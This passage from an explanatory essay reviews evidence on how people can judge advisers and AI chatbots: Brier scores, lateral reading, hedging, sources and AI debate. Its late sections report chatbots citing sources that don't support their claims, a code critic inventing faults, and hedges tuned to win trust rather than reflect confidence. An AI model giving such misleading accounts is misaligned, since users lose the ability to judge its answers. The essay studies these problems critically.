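| | Average correlation with job performance | Correlation exceeded in about nine settings out of ten | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker |
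|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | .18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | .23 | 63% |
| Work sample | .33 | .21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | −.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | .07 | −.07 | 52% |

By new estimates, structured interviews beat a coin toss by 14 points, and unstructured interviews beat it by 6. A widely cited 1998 summary put the correlation at .38 for unstructured interviews and .54 for work samples. Researchers had raised such figures because employers hire only the better scorers, which narrows the range of scores and weakens the correlation. But about 80 per cent of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had usually chosen by other methods, so most of the figures needed little correction. One critic replies that the new estimates depend on too many subjective decisions.

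The measure of performance is usually a supervisor's rating. If smooth talkers also impress supervisors, an interview that rewards smooth talk will look more accurate than it is.

The better methods have drawbacks. Sackett and colleagues note that a custom-made test takes time and money, and that work samples don't suit beginners whom the employer plans to train. The average score gap between white and Black applicants was also larger on work samples (0.67 standard deviations) than in structured interviews (0.23).

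The patient can't ask Dr Allen for a trial operation, but she can ask both doctors the same questions. She could ask each one how many patients like her recover without surgery and what would change the doctor's mind, and write down the answers before deciding whom she prefers.

### Blind assessment

Assessors can also avoid being swayed by an author's reputation if they don't know who the author is. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper, co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

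Hiding who wrote an answer leaves its polish visible. In experiments by Shekar's and Schneiders's groups, laypeople preferred AI's medical and legal answers without knowing who had written them. An assessor could have somebody rewrite all the answers in one plain style before judging them, though the rewriting might remove a useful detail.

Blind assessment can also hide useful information. In a French experiment published in 2015, anonymous CVs made employers less likely to interview applicants from minorities. The employers had volunteered, and some may previously have made allowances for disadvantages that the anonymous CVs hid.

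### Scored predictions

A record of past predictions is better evidence than a name, but somebody has to score it fairly. Recall the two financial advisers who were each right about fourteen of twenty shares, although one was 70 per cent sure of every share and the other 95 per cent. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises each prediction by

(s − x)²

where s is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first adviser's average penalty is 0.21 and the second's is 0.27. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, so the overconfident adviser did worse than a person who claimed to know nothing.

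Exaggeration can't improve this score on average. If an event really has probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever the adviser says, and the term before it is smallest when she states exactly p.

Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues scored thousands of volunteers this way in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, and picked out the top 2 per cent each year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70 per cent of these forecasters stayed in the top group the following year, far more than luck would produce.

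The method requires many questions with deadlines and clear answers, such as whether a surgeon's patient will be back at work in six months, and somebody has to wait for the answers.

### Lateral reading

Readers can learn about an unfamiliar website by leaving it to look up what others say about it, which is called lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew identified this habit by watching 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. One task was to compare the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

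All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while most of the students chose the College. The students tended to stay on each page and study its layout, references and tone. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and found out who ran each site.

Schools can teach students to check a source by searching for what others say about it. In 2022 Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues reported that students who had six 50-minute lessons on this became better at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. But in 2024 Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned unreliable sites.

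Chatbots make lateral reading harder because they merge many sources into one answer, often without naming them. The patient can still find out what back specialists who don't perform surgery say about the operation.

### Wording that admits uncertainty

A chatbot could help by telling users when to check other sources. In a September 2023 experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, the researchers began half of the answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

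When the AI hedged in the first person, people agreed with it 75 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent when it never hedged. They also got more questions right, 73 per cent compared with 64 per cent. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

However, people without AI got 74 per cent right, mostly by searching for themselves, so the hedges only made up for the harm done by an unreliable assistant. People couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers were wrong, because the researchers had attached them to right and wrong answers alike. The hedges seem to have worked as a general reminder to check, since people searched the web more often after a hedged answer (34 per cent of the time against 23).

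A reminder of this kind is useful when half the answers are wrong. If an assistant is usually right, users need to know which answers to check, and hedges help with that only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In an invented example, two advisers each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. One hedges every answer, and the other hedges 15 of her 20 wrong answers and 8 of her 80 right ones.

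| | Hedges everything | Hedges mainly when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 100 | 23 |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 20% | 65% |
| Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | no such answers | 6% |
| Errors found by checking 23 hedged answers | about 5 | 15 |

The two advisers are equally competent, but only the second adviser's hedges help a listener judge which advice is likely to be right. Those hedges have a likelihood ratio of 7.5, compared with 1 for the first adviser, who may seem more modest.

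The exact wording used to introduce an answer also affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 per cent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 per cent after "I am certain it's". A developer who swaps "pretty sure" for "fairly sure", thinking they mean the same, could change users' decisions by accident.

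There is little later evidence on whether hedges make people check answers. In a pilot study of only six people, Sohn, Hong and Park (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, 2025) found that participants opened the source for 70 per cent of hedged answers and 30 per cent of others. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, hedges were associated with slightly more requests for evidence relative to outright disagreement, but those records can't show whether the hedges caused the requests.

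### General disclaimers

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The researchers who ran the German sunscreen experiment also tested a similar warning. They showed 508 people the chatbot's account and told half of them that its data sources were unknown and might be poor. The warning didn't significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had seen the warning, but excluding these participants didn't change the result.

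People were right not to find the information less credible after the warning, because all of it was accurate. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar warning on both true and false answers. In the study, 419 people rated the accuracy of answers written by GPT-3.5 on a five-point scale. Some answers were true, some subtly false and some wildly false. Half of the participants saw a notice with every answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information.

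With the notice, average ratings fell from 3.29 to 3.13 for subtle falsehoods and from 2.56 to 2.30 for wild ones, while ratings of true answers stayed at about 4.0. So in both experiments, a warning had little effect on how people judged true information. The second experiment suggests that a warning can make people somewhat more critical of false answers, though they still rated the subtle falsehoods above the middle of the scale. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, where every answer was false, a button for checking the evidence lowered trust but a warning icon didn't.

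### Sources and visible contradictions

Links give users something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI gave each answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The last two columns of the table apply the participants' behaviour to a less accurate and a more accurate AI.

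| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right if the AI is right 50% of the time | Final answers right if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare correct ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources were the only addition that both raised acceptance of correct answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But with a more accurate AI, explanations would help more than sources alone, just as warmth helped users of an accurate chatbot in the earlier example.

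Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, participants reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24 per cent if they had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in general. The links were all real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere.

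Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers with such contradictions and 83 per cent of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. But if developers train models to avoid contradictions without making them more accurate, users will lose one of the few signs of error they can spot without knowing the subject.

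### Clarifying questions

Participants in Bean's medical experiment often left out symptoms that the chatbot needed. An AI system that asks about them should give better advice, but its questions may make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. Each scenario set firm requirements, and two of the three plans each participant received broke one of these requirements.

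The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Participants who were asked questions accepted 52 per cent of the flawed plans unchanged, compared with 39 per cent for the others. They also accepted more of the correct plans (76 per cent against 61) and spent less time reading (an average of 55 seconds against 81).

People were partly right to accept more plans, because the assistant's questions had made the plans fit their preferences better. But they were also more likely to miss an error on a subject the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of plans with such an error, compared with 43 per cent of those with an error on another subject. In one plan, the assistant respected a user's wish to install a lock herself but chose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when she needed it within a week.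 Because the assistant had followed her wishes, she might easily assume it had also checked the deadline.

In a pilot study, people found it easier to check an assistant's work against a list of requirements than to check its facts. Six of 21 people spotted a broken requirement, while only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the assistant's own sources. A patient whose chatbot asks good questions about her pain should still check its claims about surgery.

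### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other designs, known as "cognitive forcing", make people think before they can follow the advice, for example by having them commit to an answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested all three with 199 people in 2021. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong gave them suggestions.

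People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, though they still followed many. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also gave less help to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it most.

Deciding first can also make people stick to their own opinion. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague. Participants in the dot experiments also drew their own line first, and then gave too little weight to the most accurate adviser.

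Committing to an answer first doesn't make people hard to persuade either. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, all participants answered before they talked to the AI, and it still persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers. No group saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether committing helped. The method seems best suited to people who know enough to form a useful first opinion, such as doctors reading a scan, and less suited to patients, who would mostly be guessing.

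### A second adviser who criticises the first

A patient who can't find the faults in one doctor's advice could ask another doctor to look for them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this with AI. Two language models argued for opposite answers to questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question and the possible answers.

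The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that appeared in it. A debater who defended a false answer could still quote selectively, but her opponent could quote the next line. The judges therefore didn't have to trust either side's account of the text.

In an earlier study with human debaters, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people questions about long passages, with one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments included extracts from the passages but didn't improve people's accuracy. Each side argued only once, so neither could respond to the other. That may be why the later debates worked better, although the two studies also differed in their debaters, judges and texts.

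The results are more mixed when debaters have no hidden text to quote. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but on other tasks, such as mathematics, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one.

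When listeners can't check either side of a dispute, they judge it by rhetoric. If Dr Allen cites a trial and Dr Brook says it was badly run, the patient has to choose between them by their manner unless she can look up something specific, such as how many patients dropped out. Criticism also doesn't help her choose if the critic objects to right and wrong answers equally often. In 2024, OpenAI had a milder form of this problem with a model trained to find faults in computer code, which caught many real mistakes but also invented some.

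Like the followers of Goldman's guru, a critic who shares the adviser's mistakes or interests adds little.

### Does every remedy become a new proxy?

If patients start to trust doctors who hedge, cite studies and welcome criticism, doctors have a reason to do these things for show. This has already begun with citations. Sohn and colleagues cite research that found that citations raise trust in a chatbot's answer even when the sources are irrelevant, and that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support its claims. Trust fell sharply among people who looked at the mismatched sources. Since most users don't look, a developer can gain trust by adding links without checking that they support the answer.

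Hedges are even easier to produce. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes an instruction for a model to write the same correct answer in 50 ways, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes instructions for natural-sounding hesitation, such as "uh" and "I guess". The instructions limit these phrases to cases where they match the model's confidence, but a developer could leave that condition out.

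A model can also learn when to hedge from the style of its training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models on familiar and invented subjects. Internal measurements showed that the models were more uncertain about the invented ones, but none of them hedged significantly more. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia hedged in less than 1 per cent of their responses, even about time machines, apparently because encyclopedias rarely hedge. These models are far simpler than current chatbots, which developers can train to express uncertainty, but the result shows that a model's hedging may not match its uncertainty even when nobody is trying to deceive.

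Developers also have a commercial reason to adjust how much their models hedge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites users' preference for certain-sounding answers as one influence on how models speak. But when 156 people played the word game Codenames with help from an AI, they trusted it most when it expressed medium uncertainty, regardless of its accuracy. A company that cared most about gaining trust could therefore make its chatbot sound moderately unsure about everything.

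Every remedy relies on a proxy, because no check observes competence directly, but some proxies are much harder to game than others. By Spence's reasoning, a check keeps its value if an incompetent adviser has no easier way to pass it than becoming competent. Unlike practising a confident tone, practising for a work sample usually makes an applicant better at the work, as long as she doesn't know the exact task in advance.

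Checks that depend on outcomes have this advantage. Suppose a competent surgeon correctly predicts the outcomes of 90 per cent of her patients, and an incompetent one 60 per cent. The competent surgeon has a 68 per cent chance of getting at least 18 of 20 predictions right, and the incompetent one has less than a 0.5 per cent chance. Such a record has a likelihood ratio of almost 190, compared with 2.7 for fluency in the earlier example.

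That figure assumes the surgeons can't choose which cases count. If each makes 30 predictions and publishes only her best 20, the competent surgeon will almost certainly have at least 18 successes, but the incompetent one will too 58 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7, which makes the record less informative than a surgeon's fluency. To prevent this, somebody else has to record every prediction before the outcome is known.

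Surgeons can also game outcomes by choosing their patients. In 2003 David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, hospitals shifted surgery towards healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. Adjusting the death rates for the severity of patients' illness reduces the problem, but only for recorded signs of illness.

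The same distinction applies to tests of AI systems. A public ranking adjusted for answer length still depends on voters who can't check the answers. A penalty for wrong answers is harder to game if the test uses new questions, the examiner knows the answers and the developer can't choose which results to publish. An examiner can meet these conditions when asking about a drug's maximum dose. To judge advice about whether to have back surgery, she would need to follow many similar patients, with and without the operation, for months or years.
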